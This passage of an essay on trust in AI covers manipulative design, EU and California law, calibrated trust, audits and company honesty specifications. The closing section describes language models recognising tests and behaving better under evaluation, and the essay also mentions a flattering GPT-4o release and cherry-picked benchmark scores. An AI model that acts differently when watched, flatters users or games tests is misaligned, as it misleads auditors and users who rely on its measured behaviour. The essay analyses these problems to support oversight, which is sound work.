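| Hidden influence | Manipulative unless he can easily find out how the voice affects him | The same | Manipulative, since he also doesn't know about the commission |
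| Indifference to reasons | Depends on why the company chose the voice | Manipulative if the company wanted trust whether or not people had reason to give it | Manipulative, because the company uses the voice to sell, not to inform |

Under the first two definitions, the reliable and unreliable versions are either both manipulative or both not, because those definitions concern how an influence works on the user rather than how good the product is. Even Klenk's definition doesn't mention accuracy directly. A company can be indifferent to its users' reasons even when its product is excellent, and it may honestly believe in a product that is poor. Accuracy mainly affects how much harm the voice does.

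Suppose 1,000 users each have a dangerous combination of medicines. When the assistant replies in plain text, half of them also ask a pharmacist, who always spots the problem. When it replies in the warm voice, only one in ten asks. The reliable version of the assistant misses 20 combinations, which leaves 10 people in danger with text and 18 with the voice, a difference of eight. The unreliable version misses 300, which leaves 150 in danger with text and 270 with the voice, a difference of 120.

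But the voice may also attract people who would otherwise check nothing. If it brings in another 100 users with dangerous combinations, the reliable version will warn 98 of them and the unreliable version 70. Overall, the voice would protect 90 more people on the reliable assistant and 50 fewer on the unreliable one. These numbers are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones, and would want to if it cared about its users.

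The company's reason for using the voice seems the best guide to whether it is manipulating people. The reliable version is not manipulative if the company kept the voice because users understood the warnings better. It is mildly manipulative if the company kept the voice because users asked fewer questions, though it may still do more good than harm. The unreliable version is much worse if the company knew about the missed combinations or avoided finding out. If the company was honestly mistaken about its accuracy, it failed to test the product properly but did not manipulate users.

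The selling version is the clearest case of manipulation, even if its checks are accurate. Disclosing the commission would help the man, but it would not fully excuse a company that still made its assistant sound worried to sell him something. The assistant could recommend the supplement in the same voice without manipulating him if it had good evidence that he needed it and shared that evidence with him.

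### What the law forbids and requires

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Article 5 covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, but only if they are meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or do so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The article also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a similarly harmful way. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

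Article 5 combines parts of the philosophers' definitions. Subliminal techniques are hidden influences, and impairing an informed decision is close to bypassing reason. But the requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday manipulation. Selling someone a $30 supplement would probably not meet it unless the supplement was dangerous or the customer was poor, so consumer protection law would be a better way to challenge the selling version. The unreliable version could easily cause significant harm, but a regulator would have to show that the voice was a purposefully manipulative technique and not just a pleasant voice on a bad product. The Act's preamble adds that common, lawful advertising practices do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation, and that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment.

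The Act's disclosure duties for chatbots, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design any system that deals directly with people so that they know it is AI, unless this is already obvious. Organisations that use AI to recognise people's emotions from biometric data, such as their voices, must generally tell them. If the medicine assistant listened for sadness in the man's voice, he would have a right to know that, but not that the company chose the assistant's own voice to make him more trusting.

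California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not those that companies use only for customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly say that it is not. At least every three hours, the operator must by default remind users it knows are minors that they are talking to AI and should take a break. Operators must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal users, and from July 2027 they must report on it to the state every year. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

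Both laws mainly require companies to disclose that a machine is a machine. This protects people from mistaking it for a human, but the children who saw how Cog worked still wanted it as a playmate, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery worked just as well on people who thought it came from an AI. The disclosures that Smith and colleagues tested went much further than Article 50 or SB 243 requires, because they identified particular tactics and the incentives behind them during the conversation.

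## Should designers want users to trust AI at all?

Even a developer that refuses to manipulate anyone usually hopes people will trust its product. In 2023, the philosopher Giacomo Zanotti and three colleagues defended the idea of trustworthy AI. Two years later, in *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, Zanotti argued that responsible developers should make their systems deserve trust, but should not also aim to get people to trust them. He gives three reasons.

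The first is that trust depends on many circumstances and non-rational influences that may have little to do with whether a system deserves it. Drivers of the car called Iris, for instance, were calmer because it had a name and a voice. A developer that treats rising trust as a sign of quality may only be measuring how appealing the voice is. Still, *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of research, reports that systems that deserve more trust often seem more trustworthy to users, though the risk of the task and users' ideas about how the system works also matter.

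This reason also partly counts against Zanotti's conclusion. If a voice can affect trust, users will trust a system to some degree whether or not its developer considered trust. Everett and colleagues note that people treat AI as a social agent they can trust, whatever philosophers say. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) therefore argues that developers who work only on trustworthiness and ignore how users come to trust will not achieve the purpose of trustworthy AI. For example, doctors might ignore an excellent diagnostic program or always follow a mediocre one.

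Zanotti's second reason is that some common ways of winning trust are ethically questionable and hard to reconcile with the principles of trustworthy AI. This is a convincing objection to flattery and feigned concern, which can be manipulative, but not to honest methods such as publishing a system's error rates. His third reason, that people who trust a system may stop monitoring it, applies to honest methods too.

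### When people stop checking

In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, carrying about 1,500 people, ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the cable to the satellite-navigation antenna had come loose soon after the ship left Bermuda, so for more than 30 hours the navigation system had been estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The officers regularly plotted the position on a chart, but they took it from that system and did not check it against the separate radio-navigation receiver on the bridge.

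Zanotti worries about this kind of unmonitored reliance, especially because the risks of many AI systems are largely unknown. But checking everything is expensive, and sometimes it is sensible to stop. Suppose an import company uses an AI tool to fill in 1,000 customs forms a month. A form with an error costs the company $500 in fines and delays. A clerk can check a form for $5 and catches 90 per cent of errors. If *e* is the share of forms with an error, the average cost per form is

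without checking: 500*e*

with checking: 5 + 0.1 × 500*e* = 5 + 50*e*

Checking pays when 450*e* is greater than 5, which means an error rate above about 1.1 per cent.

After months of checking, the company finds that the tool gets only 0.5 per cent of forms wrong. At that rate, errors cost an average of $2.50 per form without checking, compared with a total of $5.25 per form with checking. So the company stops checking and saves $2,750 a month.

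Then the customs authority changes its product codes, and the error rate rises to 4 per cent. Each form now costs the company $20 on average, compared with $7 if it were checked. The company is losing an extra $13,000 a month without knowing it, because it used to learn the error rate by checking the forms. If inspectors discover the errors six months later, the company will have lost $78,000, more than it saved in two years of not checking.

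The company was right to stop checking every form, given what it knew. Its mistake was to keep relying on an old error rate after it had stopped collecting the information it needed to detect a change. Zanotti's argument is strongest here, because the better a tool's record, the more reason its users have to stop checking, and the longer a new fault can go unnoticed.

### Spot checks and outside monitors

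Instead of checking every form or none, the company could have the clerk check 50 a month, chosen at random. This would cost $250, less than a tenth of what the company saves by not checking them all. It could then go back to full checking whenever she finds at least two errors in a month. That would happen in only about 2 per cent of months at the old error rate but 54 per cent at the new one, so the company would have about a 90 per cent chance of noticing the problem within three months. Its average loss before noticing would be about $24,000 instead of $78,000.

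Spot checks work less well when errors are rare but very expensive. If an error cost $50,000 and the tool made one in every 5,000 forms, a check would save $9 on average and cost $5, so the company should check every form. A clerk who checked only 50 a month would come across an error about once in eight years, too rarely to notice if the error rate had doubled.

They also depend on the clerk staying alert. If she has come to trust the tool, she may skim the forms and catch only 20 per cent of errors. Even at an error rate of 4 per cent, a check would then save $4 on average, which is less than it costs. Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The company could similarly add forms with known errors to the clerk's pile.

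An outside auditor can notice changes sooner because it sees more cases. If 100 similar companies each sent the same auditor the results of 50 checks a month, the rise in the error rate would increase the errors found from roughly 20 a month to 180, and the auditor would notice within days. The clerks could then trust the tool while the auditor monitored it.

This answers much of Zanotti's third argument, but only if the auditor does not start trusting the tool as well. The auditor must also be free to report bad news, which a vendor checking its own product may be reluctant to do. And monitors find only the kinds of failure they look for. If the tool were also sending the companies' price lists to a stranger, checking forms would not reveal it. Spot checks and auditors therefore work better against known risks than against the unknown ones Zanotti mentions.

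### Calibrated trust

Most engineers who study the subject want users to have some trust in AI, but not as much as possible. In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See published a review, *Trust in Automation*, that became the standard reference for this position. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, because people who trust a system too much misuse it by relying on it when they shouldn't, while those who trust it too little may not use it at all.

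Lee and See distinguished calibration, the match between a person's trust and a system's abilities, from resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust varies with the level of ability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. In the customs example, suppose two of the original five errors a month were in 950 forms for clothing and three were in 50 forms for chemicals. A clerk who thinks the tool gets 0.5 per cent of forms wrong is right on average, but she doesn't know which forms to check. Checking the chemical forms costs $250 a month and saves $1,350, while checking the clothing forms costs $4,750 and saves $900.

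More recent writers recommend calibrated trust for language models too. Eva Parashou argues that complete trust in them may never be possible, because they are opaque and lack human intentions. She thinks people should instead aim for confidence that matches a model's abilities, its limits and the context. She adds that people who understand the models better aren't always more confident in them, because they often know that a model can sound certain while being wrong. She wants developers to build models that explain their reasoning and acknowledge uncertainty.

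Calibration also addresses the risk that people may not use a good system, which Zanotti's three arguments leave out. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* describes "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes prefer human judgement even though the algorithm is better on average. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the phenomenon in 2015. In their experiments, people chose whether to stake their pay on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm forecast were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

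If the import company abandons the tool after one embarrassing fine, its clerks will have to fill in the forms by hand. At an error rate of 2 per cent, they will produce 20 faulty forms a month instead of five, which will cost the company another $7,500 a month plus the clerks' time. In medicine, a patient can die because a doctor ignored a reliable warning. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes trust as a strategy for acting under uncertainty. A doctor who refused to act on anything she hadn't verified herself could treat very few patients.

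People can be cautious about AI without undertrusting it. They are generally more sceptical of AI in healthcare and criminal justice than in sorting data. This scepticism can be reasonable even if they think AI is equally accurate in all three, because a mistake in a prison sentence does much more harm than one in a spreadsheet. A judge may have calibrated trust in a program that is right 95 per cent of the time and still refuse to use it.

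### Trusting until something looks wrong

Another proposal, called *caveat usor* (Latin for "let the user beware"), is that people may trust AI but should suspend their trust when they see signs of failure. This requires less of users than constant checking, and it resembles how people treat one another. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in 2010 that listeners are always alert, mostly without conscious effort, to the possibility that others are mistaken or lying. For example, someone who trusts a colleague notices when he contradicts himself, even though she doesn't verify everything he says.

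How well this works depends on what failures look like. Suppose the clerk stops checking forms and only glances at each one as she sends it. If a quarter of the errors look odd, such as a shipment of shirts that weighs 40 tonnes, she will see ten odd forms a month after the rise in the error rate, instead of one or two. She would probably notice the change sooner than if she carefully checked 50 forms, and with almost no effort. But if only one error in 100 looks odd, she will see one about every ten weeks and may dismiss it as a fluke.

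Language models' failures are often hard to notice because a false answer can be as fluent as a true one. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were only slightly better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Developers can help by making failures easier to see, for example by highlighting form entries where the tool's confidence was low. Without such help, a "let the user beware" approach leaves users responsible for catching errors they can't see.

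Visible signs may not be enough either. Letters on the Royal Majesty's navigation display showed that the system was no longer using satellites, but the officers didn't notice them. On the last evening, the officer on watch didn't see a buoy he was expecting but assumed the ship had passed it. He trusted the system so much that he explained away the evidence against it. Nguyen, who thinks of trust as an unquestioning attitude, would expect it to survive a passing doubt. So users need to decide in advance what would make them stop and check, because once something goes wrong, their trust may affect how they interpret it.

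### Healthy distrust

In *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025), Paaßen and colleagues argue that people can have good reason to distrust a system that works well. They criticise frameworks that list requirements for trustworthy AI and seem to be based on the assumption that people will trust a system that meets them all and "become enthusiastic users and customers". Such frameworks leave open whether people will trust that system and whether they should.

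Paaßen and colleagues use the term "healthy distrust" for a justified, careful attitude towards particular uses of AI. Their example is a health-risk score used by an insurer. Even if the software is certified and meets every technical requirement, customers can reasonably distrust it because the insurer's interests may conflict with theirs.

Making the score more accurate would not remove the conflict. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, of whom 100 are seriously ill and cost it $20,000 each a year, while the other 900 cost $2,000 each. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least $3,800 to cover its costs. With a perfect score, it could charge the ill customers $20,000 and everyone else $2,000. Healthy customers would have reason to welcome that score, but an ill customer would pay $16,200 more, and a less accurate score might have been better for her.

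A checklist can cover how an organisation uses a system as well as how accurate it is, and the European guidelines include fairness and accountability among their seven requirements. But a certificate covers only the uses that the certifier considered. An insurer could buy the score to offer customers free check-ups, then start using it to set prices a year later. A law against setting prices by health would do more to reassure customers than a better score. In the United States, for example, the Affordable Care Act stops insurers from charging individuals more for health cover because they are ill.

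*Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* reports an argument that someone can trust and distrust the same thing in different respects. The ill customer might trust the score's prediction, and even show it to her doctor, while distrusting what the insurer will do with it. Researchers quoted there also regard some distrust as good for society, since watchful people can prevent misbehaviour and keep institutions in check if proper oversight exists to act on their concerns.

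Without such oversight, healthy distrust may do little to help the person who feels it. The customer can refuse to share her data, but the insurer might then refuse to cover her. She could also become suspicious of all health software and ignore a warning that would have helped her. Paaßen and colleagues are right that a certificate doesn't oblige anyone to trust, but distrust is useful mainly when people can act on it, for example by appealing a decision, changing insurers or complaining to a regulator.

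### Disagreements of substance and of wording

Some of these disagreements come from different uses of the word "trust". *Between map and maze*, a review of 82 publications on healthcare AI, found that 12 treated trust as a belief or confidence in a system, while 19 described it as an attitude of willingness to trust. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), based on discussions among heads of research institutes at George Washington University, argues that there is no generally accepted definition of "trustworthy AI" because people with four different worldviews understand trust differently.

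The dispute between Zanotti and the supporters of calibrated trust is partly of this kind. Zanotti is concerned with a state of mind that can lead people to stop monitoring. For Lee and See, trust is an attitude that can be accurate, and it doesn't rule out checking. A clerk who knows that the customs tool seldom makes mistakes and still checks 50 forms a month has calibrated trust in their sense. Zanotti could approve of everything she does and say that she merely relies on the tool. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) mentions a term for this, "reliance without trust", which also covers reliance with a little trust.

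But they would disagree about a good system that people underrate. A developer that cared only about calibration would not object to giving the tax chatbot a more confident tone for someone who underrates it. Zanotti would probably call this one of the questionable ways of fostering trust. It also has a practical problem, because the tone would not change if an update made the chatbot worse. Published test results would correct the user's belief too, and could later show her if accuracy fell.

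Zanotti's position also conflicts with *caveat usor*, because one requires monitoring even when nothing seems wrong and the other allows people to wait for a sign of trouble. Which is better depends on the system. Waiting is reasonable with a holiday translation app, whose mistakes soon become obvious and do little harm, but it would be reckless with software that calculates radiation doses, because the first sign of a fault may be an injured patient.

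Healthy distrust differs from all these positions because it concerns what a system is used for. Lee and See included a system's purpose among the bases of trust, so their idea of appropriate trust can account for the insurer's customers. But researchers who measure calibration by comparing people's beliefs with a system's accuracy will miss the problem, because the ill customer may be worried precisely because she knows how accurate the score is.

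A developer can decide what to aim for without first settling what trust is. It can measure how often users accept the system's wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones, then try to reduce both, giving more weight to whichever does more harm. A warm voice that makes people accept everything would stop them rejecting right answers but lead them to accept more wrong ones. Neither measurement would help the developer detect the problem at the insurer, which might accept only correct scores. To find the problem there, the developer would have to ask what the insurer planned to do with the scores before selling it the software.

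## How can a developer show that a system deserves trust?

Users can't inspect a system themselves, and they have good reason not to take the developer's word that it is trustworthy. Even a developer that has built a trustworthy system therefore has to prove it to them.

### Competence and alignment

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, argue that people who trust an AI assistant are also trusting its developer. In their view, proof that an assistant deserves trust has to cover the competence and alignment of both. Competence is the ability to do what users expect, and alignment is a fit with users' values and interests.

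Users can therefore misplace their trust in four ways. The assistant may be incompetent at an important task, such as managing their savings, or its developer may lack the skill to make it safe. The assistant may also be misaligned by accident. If a developer trains a medical assistant on amateur advice from a Reddit forum, it may learn to sound convincing while recommending something dangerous. Finally, the developer's interests may conflict with the user's, as with the used-car agent's commission. An assistant that favours hotels which pay its developer may be excellent at booking holidays, so a test of its competence would not reveal the problem.

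On this account, a user's trust is justified when her evidence gives her good reason to think the assistant and its developer deserve it. She is then entitled to trust them but has no duty to, and her trust can still be misplaced, because good evidence is sometimes misleading. Evidence also reduces how much she needs to trust them. For example, a patient who knows nothing about her surgeon's character can still have confidence in the licensing rules and laws that bind the hospital.

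Manzini and colleagues want developers and others to gather evidence at three levels:

- **Design.** Developers test the assistant, study how people react to it and keep watching it after release.
- **Organisational practice.** The company publishes its principles, sets up review bodies, and has people who did not build the assistant test it.
- **Outside governance.** Regulators, auditors and professional bodies check that the company's own checks work, and users have somewhere to complain.

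Good design is not enough to show that a system deserves trust, because large models can behave in ways their developers did not foresee and a company that runs a personal assistant learns a great deal about its users. Internal practices are not enough either, because a company's commercial aims may compete with its principles, and it may have legitimate safety reasons to keep some information secret.

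A developer's claim is more useful if someone could show it to be false. For example, one leaked contract could disprove "No hotel can pay to change the order of results", while "Our assistant puts you first" is almost impossible to disprove. Manzini and colleagues regard even good documentation as a signal of trustworthiness rather than full proof, because assistants are complex and act with some independence.

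They do not settle how much testing is enough or whose interests an assistant should serve. The second question is serious for systems that judge other people. The developer of a hiring tool, for example, would also need evidence that the tool treats applicants fairly.

### Trust cues that are hard to fake

Evidence helps only if people notice it and interpret it correctly. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) set three conditions for a good trust cue. The developer must use the cue truthfully, it must reflect something that makes the system trustworthy, and the intended users must draw roughly the right conclusion from it.

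A hypothetical app called HealthChecker suggests diagnoses to patients and sends them to the patients' doctors. It also shows which symptoms led to each suggestion. A doctor can judge whether that explanation makes medical sense, so it is a good cue to the app's quality. It is a poor cue for a patient who can't judge it and may simply assume that software able to explain itself must be good. Researchers can test for this problem by varying how good the system is and seeing whether people's trust changes with it.

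Truthfulness is the hardest condition to secure, because dishonest developers won't admit that they are dishonest. Liao and Sundar borrow the idea of costly signalling from evolutionary psychology. Animals and people often gain by exaggerating their good qualities, so a signal stays reliable only if those who lack the quality would find it too hard to send. They recommend that the industry favour "expensive" cues. Thorough documentation, a record of successful audits and certification by an established board take more money and effort than displaying an accuracy figure.

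To be informative, though, a cue must cost the developer of a bad system much more than the developer of a good one. Expense alone proves little. A rich company can pay for beautiful charts whether its system is good or bad, and Liao and Sundar acknowledge that a small honest company may be unable to afford certification.

A promise to pay for errors can have this property. Suppose two tax chatbots answer correctly 95 and 80 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer costs the user $180 in penalties. Each developer considers charging $15 a question and promising to refund any penalty. The accurate chatbot would cost its developer an average of $9 a question in refunds (0.05 × $180), leaving $6. The inaccurate one would cost $36 (0.20 × $180), a loss of $21 on every question. If *L* is the refund and *p* the price, the promise is affordable only for the better developer when

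(error rate of the good system) × *L* < *p* < (error rate of the bad system) × *L*

which here means any price between $9 and $36. A friendly tone would cost both developers the same, which is almost nothing.

A guarantee is good evidence of quality only if it is easy to claim on. If a twenty-page form means that only one user in ten claims, the inaccurate chatbot costs its developer $3.60 a question and still earns $11.40. O'Neill's sock shop was convincing partly because it took returns without questions. A guarantee is also worth little if the company may go bankrupt before the tax authority notices the mistakes.

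A developer can easily publish test results that overstate how reliable its system is. On a test of 50 questions, a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of scoring 90 per cent or more. If the developer runs 20 such tests and publishes only the best result, the chance that it can report a score that high rises to 63 per cent. The developer could also train the chatbot on the test questions. An outside tester who writes new questions and publishes the result whatever it is would prevent both.

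| Trust cue | Cost to the developer of a poor system | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | The same as for anyone else | It sounds the same however often the system is wrong |
| Published test result | Low if the developer picks the test, high if an independent tester does | The test may not resemble the user's task |
| Outside audit | The price of fixing the faults, or of finding a lenient auditor | The auditor may want to be hired again, or may not look at the fault that matters |
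| Liability promise | A payment for each error that someone claims for | Few people may claim, and money can't undo some harms |

In the HealthChecker example, Liao and Sundar treat a certificate from the company's own review board as a reliable sign to patients that the system deserves trust. This seems too generous, because a company can appoint a friendly board for much less money than it would take to fix a bad product.

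### The European Union's seven requirements

The European Commission's expert group had to say what evidence should be about. Its 2019 guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements. For a hiring tool, they would mean roughly the following:

1. **Human agency and oversight:** recruiters can question the ranking and overrule it.
2. **Technical robustness and safety:** the tool works reliably, resists attack and does little damage when it fails.
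3. **Privacy and data governance:** the vendor protects applicants' files and checks the quality of its data.
4. **Transparency:** applicants know that software is assessing them, and someone can explain the result.
5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the tool does not mark down parents for career breaks.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being:** the vendor considers wider effects, including energy use.
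7. **Accountability:** auditors can examine the tool, and applicants it has wronged can get redress.

Several of these requirements protect people who never use the system, and do so more directly than the attributes in Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's 2011 paper. The group later turned the requirements into a voluntary self-assessment list. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the guidelines as the backbone of the AI Act's approach to trustworthiness.

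Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the European Commission took too narrow a view of trustworthiness when it proposed the Act in 2021. The proposal banned systems with "unacceptable" risks and allowed high-risk ones onto the market if their remaining risks were "acceptable", so in effect it treated systems with acceptable risks as trustworthy.

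Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement, and Europe's proposed AI Act left most of that judgement to developers. A vendor may find it acceptable for its tool to reject one good applicant in 50 by mistake, but the applicants may not, and engineering expertise can't settle the disagreement. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that such judgements support trustworthiness only if the people making them have legitimacy.

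Laux and colleagues also object to deciding whether a system is trustworthy before it goes on sale. They think trustworthiness has to be maintained through repeated checks, communication with the public and ways to hold people to account. The customs tool, for example, would have passed an inspection on its first day. They add that some safeguards may win trust without making a system more trustworthy. In a Japanese experiment they describe, more people preferred a nursing-care plan prepared with AI when researchers assured them that a human still took part in the decision. A developer could therefore gain trust by appointing an overseer who approves everything.

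The final Act, adopted in 2024, still requires that the remaining risks of high-risk systems be acceptable, and it lets the vendor of a hiring tool assess its own product. But it also requires vendors to monitor their systems after sale and gives people a right to an explanation of many high-risk decisions about them. These two requirements partly answer the objection about timing, though the Act leaves developers much of the power to decide what is acceptable.

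In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis (2024) points out that EU documents make trust a selling point but never define it. This makes "trustworthy AI" what political theorists call an empty signifier, a term vague enough for people with opposing aims to support. Companies can read it as a call for robust software, and ethicists can read it as a call for respect for rights. In 2020 the Commission named lack of trust as a main obstacle to the uptake of AI, and promoting uptake is one of the Act's stated purposes. Metzinger made an early version of this criticism when he complained that trustworthy AI was a marketing story.

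A government can sincerely want people to use AI and also want the AI to be good. These aims conflict only when a safeguard would slow sales, so evidence of the government's priorities should come from those cases. According to Bareis, the European Parliament proposed a binding assessment of how general-purpose AI affects fundamental rights, and industry lobbying reduced it to transparency rules. But under the 2019 guidelines, developers should not proceed with a system in its current form if it involves no ethically acceptable trade-off, which suggests the guidelines were not written only to promote AI.

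The best defence of such lists is that nobody can check everything. In *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, Ho and Caals (2024) see the Act's requirements as proxies for trustworthiness that divide the work of checking among developers, the organisations that deploy AI, users and regulators. They compare this to a hospital, where doctors, nurses and pharmacists have separate but connected tasks and each depends on the others' procedures. A recruiter, for example, can ask a vendor for error rates by age and sex without understanding neural networks. Another effect, according to *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022), is that the law, rather than personal opinion, now defines what counts as trustworthy. A rejected applicant can therefore cite a legal standard instead of relying on her own sense of unfairness.

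Ho and Caals accept that the standard proxies will not suit every new system, and they expect regulators to develop others through supervised trials. A more immediate weakness is that a bad developer can tick "yes" on a self-assessment form as easily as a good one. The seven requirements are useful as questions, but the answers are good evidence only if someone other than the developer can check them.

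### What companies promise about honesty

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and OpenAI have published long documents about how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's document, which it calls a constitution, sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people set themselves. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present, though it may withhold information. It should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and it may appeal to their emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This rule is close to Klenk's idea of manipulation, in which the manipulator doesn't care whether people see good reasons. The constitution also warns that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

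OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, covers similar topics. The 2025 versions say that models should by default not mislead users, whether by making false statements or by withholding facts that would materially change their understanding. Models should also avoid flattery, express uncertainty where it matters and not steer users towards an agenda. Both companies admit that their training is imperfect and that models may not behave as the documents describe.

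Because these promises concern behaviour, anyone with access to a model can test some of them. A tester can submit the same weak business plan twice, once as her own and once as a rival's, and see whether the chatbot is kinder about hers. The results can be informative without being conclusive. A chatbot that lied in 1 per cent of conversations would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 without a lie, so 300 conversations without one suggest a lower rate. But even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean lies in 10,000 conversations a day if the chatbot has 10 million daily. Testers would need about 3,000 conversations without a lie to rule out that rate with the same confidence.

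Outsiders have a much harder time checking what a company rewarded during training. A model that follows every published rule about honesty might still have learned to end its answers in ways that keep people talking. To find out, an investigator would need the company's training records and internal measurements.

A written rule also does little if nobody tests whether models follow it. The Model Spec already said models should not be sycophantic when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI later acknowledged that none of the tests it used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy. The rule did at least let critics hold OpenAI to its own standard. A company that wants people to believe such a promise could publish a test for it and report every new version's score, even when the score is bad.

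### Auditors under the White House accord

Leading companies in the United States have agreed to let outsiders check more of their work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that six firms had signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

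The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed to some, which Stan (2026) describes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish.

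Under this timetable, auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist. The standards will also be internal, so an auditor might confirm that a company had followed its own rules without judging whether those rules were good enough. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. A critical and detailed audit report could justify such confidence. Hiring an auditor is much weaker evidence, because a company with an unsafe model can hire one too.

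A developer that pays its auditor may influence the result. Laux and colleagues raised this problem about the proposed AI Act, under which developers could choose their assessor and would pay its fee. An assessor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, especially if a few large developers provide most of the work. The same incentive exists when a company hires its own auditor under the accord.

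An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect the accuracy of their reports. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) describe assigning auditors to some factories at random, paying them from a central fund and having other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Auditors of AI may have more room for leniency, since judging whether a model is safe is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. Open Magazine says Washington is considering giving the accord legal force, and a government that did so could adopt similar rules.

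### Models that recognise tests

Even an independent auditor will get the wrong answer if a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites a report on this problem by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, subtitled "Why frontier AI models are getting harder to test". Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then.

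A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, but auditors can't assume that it won't. Suppose a model misleads users in 5 per cent of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Auditors will measure a rate of 0.5 per cent. Even 100,000 tests of the same kind won't correct this error, because they will only make the estimate of 0.5 per cent more precise.

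Volkswagen's emissions fraud worked in a similar way. The company's software recognised official test conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a language model may learn what tests look like from its training data without anyone intending it.

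A sample of real conversations is the closest equivalent to a road test for a chatbot. The developer holds the conversations, so auditors need its permission to read them, and users lose some privacy even if the developer removes their names. Auditors can also build tests out of real tasks, which are harder for the system to recognise as tests. This is easy for a hiring tool, since an auditor can run last year's applications through it and compare the results with careful human assessments. It is much harder for an agent that works for hours with access to someone's email and bank account, because the auditor has to imitate everything the agent might look at.

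A liability promise avoids this difficulty, because the company pays for mistakes in actual use, however well the model did in tests. But users can claim only for mistakes they discover, and someone a chatbot has misled may never know she has a claim.
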